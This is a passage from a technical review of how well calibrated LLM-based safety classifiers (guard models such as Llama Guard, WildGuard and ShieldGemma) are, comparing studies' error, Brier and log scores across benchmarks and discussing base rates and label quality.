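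The measure in the 1/ε³ result weights each group's error by its share of all cases, so a small ε does not guarantee good calibration in a small group. With ε = 0.01, a model could have a 50-point gap throughout a group that makes up 2% of cases and still meet the target. To limit that gap to 5 points, the developer would have to set ε to 0.001, which takes about 1,000 times as much data at the worst-case rate.

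## Calibration of the classifiers that screen language models for harm (2024 to 2026)

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It checks a user's prompt before the main model answers, or the reply before the user sees it, and the operator blocks what it labels unsafe. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard series, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. Since 2024 several studies have measured how well such models are calibrated, mostly on benchmarks where harmful text is far more common than an operator would expect in ordinary traffic.

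### Where the probability comes from

A guard model gives its verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing it, the model computes a logit for every word that could come next. To get a probability, an evaluator takes only the logits of the two verdict words and applies the temperature scaling formula given earlier, with T = 1. If the logits are 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the probability of harm is 0.88.

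An evaluator who cannot see a model's logits can ask the model to state its confidence. Hu collected both logit-based confidence and stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, from six general-purpose models acting as moderators. Stated confidence had the lower ECE for all six (4% to 19%, against 13% to 37% for the logits). But logit-based confidence better separated wrong verdicts from correct ones, so it is more useful for choosing which items a person should review.

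The probabilities that models state are also too coarse for very rare events. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) audited a model that extracts facts from police reports of road crashes. In 2.4 million answers, the model never gave a probability below 1%. For an event that happens in 0.1% of crashes, the model's average probability is at least ten times too high, however well it ranks the reports, but the calibration error could still be as low as 0.9 percentage points.

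Reasoning before the verdict can make a guard's logits less useful. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* put nearly all its scores at 0 or 1, probably because its reasoning had already determined the verdict. A guard in the same study that gave only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

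Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine openly available guard models on twelve benchmarks. Seven benchmarks contained prompts, four contained replies, and one contained both prompts and replies from attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers measured the ECE of the models' confidence with 15 equal-width bins and regarded an ECE above 10% as poor.

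On prompts, the average expected calibration error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On replies, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0%. Several of the classifiers gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

These averages combine benchmarks with very different base rates. The two guards at either end of the prompt ranking show how much this matters:

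| Prompt benchmark | Share harmful | Llama Guard: harmful prompts missed | Llama Guard: ECE | WildGuard: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 53% | 11.0% | 19.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 29% | 9.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 61% | 28.6% | 19.7% |
| XSTest | 44% | 17% | 20.5% | 5.0% |
| Aegis | 65% | 40% | 29.6% | 12.0% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 13% | 32.6% | 4.4% |
| HarmBench | 100% | 50% | 68.1% | 6.3% |

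WildGuard has the lower average ECE, but Llama Guard has the lower ECE on the two benchmarks with the smallest share of harmful prompts. The low base rate may explain this, but so may the benchmarks' different definitions of harm. An operator whose traffic is mostly harmless therefore can't assume from the average that WildGuard is better calibrated. Llama Guard's 11% ECE on ToxicChat is not very reassuring either, because the model missed more than half of the harmful prompts there.

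A guard can also get a perfect ECE on benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts by labelling everything unsafe with 100% confidence, which is another case of the forecaster's dilemma. Contextual calibration, one of the corrections that Liu and colleagues tried, shows the effect. It divides the guard's probabilities by those the guard gives for a blank input. Llama Guard 2 gave a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies its odds of harm by about 90 and turns a 1% probability of harm into 48%. Its average ECE on prompts improved from 22.9% to 20.0% because it did much better on the benchmarks where harm is common, but its ECE rose from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI Moderation and from 15.9% to 22.8% on ToxicChat.

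Temperature scaling was less erratic but helped little when Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better. It reduced the first Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the temperature from XSTest reduced it to 26.0%.

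### Adversarial prompts

On the adversarial benchmark, the six guards that can judge prompts had an average ECE of 50.8% on them, while all nine guards averaged 20.3% on replies. (The paper's own average for prompts, 54.0%, leaves out WildGuard.) Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial prompts differ more from a guard's training data than the replies do. They single out WildGuard, which had an ECE of 34.9% on the prompts despite an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful.)

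If WildGuard's F1 score of 92.8% and its ECE of 34.9% describe the same verdicts, at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from underconfidence, meaning that WildGuard flagged many prompts correctly but with low confidence. An F1 score that high is possible only if at most about 13% of the verdicts are wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the error rate, because confidence never exceeds 100%. Correct verdicts with low confidence do no harm when an operator blocks at 0.5, but ECE cannot distinguish them from confident misses.

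Liu and colleagues also found that a guard's ECE depended on which chatbot had written the reply. One guard had an ECE of 3.0% on replies from Qwen and 30.1% on replies from Solar. Those sets contained only 62 and 45 replies, so part of the difference may be noise.

### The same items for guards and general-purpose models

Hu's balanced benchmark, Safety-Flag, takes about 200 items from each of its seven sources. Six general-purpose models and four guards judged the same items. These are the results for the general-purpose models:

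| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 12.6% | 3.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 16.8% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 19.5% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 19.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 36.8% | 11.8% |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo had almost the same ECE, but OLMo missed six times as many harmful items. Hu kept Qwen2.5-32B out of the main ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision, though that could hardly explain such a large difference in missed items.

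Hu also computed ECE separately for harmful and harmless items to show the direction of the errors. OLMo's ECE was 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones, while Llama's was 3% and 73%. These figures show which mistakes each model makes, but they don't test calibration fairly because they group the items by outcome.

Recalibration helped far more here than in the 2024 audit, probably because Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Both halves came from the same seven benchmarks and had the same base rate. An operator who fits a temperature on a public benchmark and applies it to real traffic is closer to the situation of Liu and colleagues with XSTest.

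Small changes to the prompt also changed the results. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of immoral actions that OLMo missed in one benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, while the share of acceptable actions it flagged rose from 3% to 73%. A calibration figure for a general-purpose model therefore applies only to the exact prompt used to measure it.

The four guards had average ECEs between 8% and 18%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models, and raised fewer false alarms. But ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed about a third. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it let through most of the harmful items in one broad benchmark.

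Good calibration can save reviewers' time. When Hu sent the least confident half of the items to people, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a guard that decides a case only if its confidence passes a threshold. Training for better calibration raised the share of cases the guard decided itself from about two fifths to about three quarters. Without that training, it looked accurate because it decided only the easy cases.

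### Errors at high confidence

*Safety Reconstructed* presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard that estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and compares that with how probable it would be if it were safe, instead of predicting a verdict word. The paper argues that ECE is not enough to judge guards, because it averages errors over the whole range of confidence, while operators suffer most from confidently wrong verdicts, which a rule that sends doubtful cases to people will never catch. It also measures the share of all cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard did well on both ECE and this measure, and Qwen3Guard did much worse.

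The study compared 13 guards in all. Here are six of them, with figures averaged over benchmarks (the ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and higher is better):

| Guard | Ranking score | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
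| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 71.8 | 16.1% | 0.166 | 0.51 |

Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of the 13 classifiers at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but eighth on ECE. Llama Guard 3 was ninth at ranking and second on ECE.

Llama Guard 4 is the most worrying entry, although its ECE and Brier score are unremarkable. Its log score is more than twice as bad as the 0.69 a guard would get by assigning every request a 50% probability of harm, yet its Brier score of 0.127 is about half the 0.25 that such a guard would get. Only errors made with near-certainty can produce this combination. If all its verdicts were nearly certain, the Brier score would mean that about 12.7% were wrong, and the log score would imply that the guard typically gave the right answer a probability of around one in 600,000 in those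 cases. Even a blocking threshold of 0.1% would miss a harmful request with a score that low.

Although LLaDA-Guard leads on average, it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks. On OpenAI Moderation, its ECE was 16.0%, compared with 7.1% for Llama Guard 3.

Five of the seven benchmarks also appear in the 2024 audit, which reported quite different figures for the same guards. These are the figures for the three that contain only prompts:

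| Guard and benchmark | ECE in Liu and colleagues | ECE in *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 13.9% | 7.7% |
| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard, XSTest | 5.0% | 3.3% |

The later figure is lower every time, often by about half. Differences in the instructions to the guard, the bins or the exact definition of ECE could all contribute to the gap. Until someone explains the discrepancy, comparing different guards using ECEs from different studies is unreliable.

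### Confidence about hidden intentions

*ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tested six general-purpose models on 2,817 conversations in which a user pursues a harmful goal over several messages. Each model stated the goal in one sentence and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. This task is harder than labelling a conversation unsafe, and the models were not dedicated safety classifiers, but operators do use such models to judge conversations.

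Kim and colleagues report the error rate among answers with at least 90% confidence, whereas *Safety Reconstructed* divides the number of high-confidence errors by the total number of cases. If a model gives 100 of 1,000 answers with high confidence and 30 of those are wrong, the rate is 30% by the first definition and 3% by the second.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Errors at 90% confidence or more |
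|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.3% | 0.206 | 0.254 | 14.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 61.2% | 0.259 | 0.292 | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 59.9% | 0.279 | 0.303 | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.2% | 0.362 | 0.356 | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.0% | 0.384 | 0.375 | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 0.417 | 0.416 | 47.7% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 10% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence or more. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on about 15% of such answers and Qwen3 on about 48%. Kimi K2's ECE was only 5 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's, but its error rate at high confidence was twice as high. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than GPT-4.1 on ECE and the Brier score but worse on confident errors, so an operator who acts only on confident answers might prefer GPT-4.1 despite its worse average scores.

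The Brier scores are poor even for the best model. If Claude Sonnet 4 had written "60%" after every answer, its score would have improved from 0.254 to 0.239, and the other five models would have improved more by doing the same. All six are 2025 models, so we can infer little from these figures about the models now in use.

### Predicting an unsafe reply from its first words

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to estimate the probability that a chatbot's full reply will be unsafe when the chatbot has produced only the first few tokens. For each opening, they had the chatbot finish the reply 16 times and another model judge each version. They used the share judged unsafe as the training target.

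The guard was tested on three chatbots and three sets of prompts, after ten tokens. Its Brier scores ranged from 0.004 to 0.069 and its ECE from 0.7% to 9.9%. Compared with 13 other methods, it had the best Brier score in all nine combinations of chatbot and prompt set, and the best ECE in eight. With Qwen3-8B as the chatbot, its Brier score on one set of prompts was 0.014 and its ECE was 2.5%, compared with 0.115 and 9.8% for the best alternative.

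These Brier scores are not comparable with the others in this section. The usual score compares a probability with an outcome of 0 or 1, so a correct forecast of 30% still scores 0.21 on average. Huang and colleagues instead compare the probability with the unsafe share of 16 replies, which cuts that unavoidable error to a sixteenth, or about 0.013 for the same forecast. The comparison between guards also favours theirs, since it was trained on targets made in the same way, while many of the other guards were built to classify the text they are given rather than predict how it would continue.

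### From benchmarks to real traffic

Together, the studies are good evidence that guards are often miscalibrated and that the size of the error depends heavily on the data, but much weaker evidence about how well calibrated guards are when harm is rare. Safety-Flag was designed so that half of its examples are harmful. LLaDA-Guard's formula for the probability of harm assumes that safe and unsafe text are equally common, and *Safety Reconstructed* acknowledges that the real proportion is often unknown.

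Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a balanced benchmark, and the harmful and harmless requests in real traffic look like those in the benchmark. The odds of harm then shrink in proportion to the odds in the traffic:

| Stated probability of harm | Actual frequency if 1% of traffic is harmful | Actual frequency if 0.1% is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
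| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. An operator who knows the base rate can adjust the probabilities for it, but only approximately, because real requests differ from benchmark items. XSTest, for example, contains harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, so a guard may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary questions about cooking or homework.

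The base rate can also change which model is best. Hu calculated the average loss from false alarms and misses at different base rates, and found that OLMo was the best model when at most 5% of content is harmful. But if a miss is no worse than a false alarm and 5% of content is harmful, OLMo's average loss is 0.12 per item, compared with 0.05 for flagging nothing. Filters become worthwhile when misses are much worse than false alarms. With 1% harmful content and misses 100 times as bad, the average loss is 1.0 for flagging nothing, 0.64 for OLMo and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-32B.

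ToxicChat comes closest to real use, since its prompts are from people who tried an online chatbot. Even there, 13% of the prompts are harmful by the benchmark's definition, which covers toxicity in general rather than just catastrophic requests.

### When models supply the labels

Several of these studies rely on models to decide what counts as harmful or correct. Hu checked the labels of 150 items by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel them. Agreement was high overall, but on the 25 items from Aegis, the two models agreed more with each other (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than with the benchmark (0.68 and 0.61). Either some of the benchmark's labels are wrong or the two models make the same mistakes, and 25 items are too few to tell which.

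In ObjexMT, GPT-4.1 scored every answer, including its own. Kim and colleagues chose the pass mark using 300 answers labelled by two experts. About 18% of the answers that passed at that mark were wrong according to the experts. If that rate holds for the whole benchmark, the models were less accurate and more overconfident than the table shows.

Label errors matter most when harm is rare. In one test, the model that labelled replies for ProbGuard labelled 5.8% of safe replies and 94.4% of unsafe replies as unsafe. On a balanced test set, the two kinds of error largely cancel out in the total number labelled unsafe. If only 1% of replies were unsafe, the same model would label about 6.7% unsafe. A guard calibrated to those labels would overstate the risk almost sevenfold, and a guard that output the true risk would appear badly miscalibrated when measured against them.

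The 2024 audit gives a single ECE for HarmBench's 239 prompts, which cover seven areas, from copyright violations to chemical and biological weapons. This average could also hide a guard that is reliable on copyright but confidently wrong about weapons. A separate ECE for weapons would have a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points, because there are only about 34 prompts per area.
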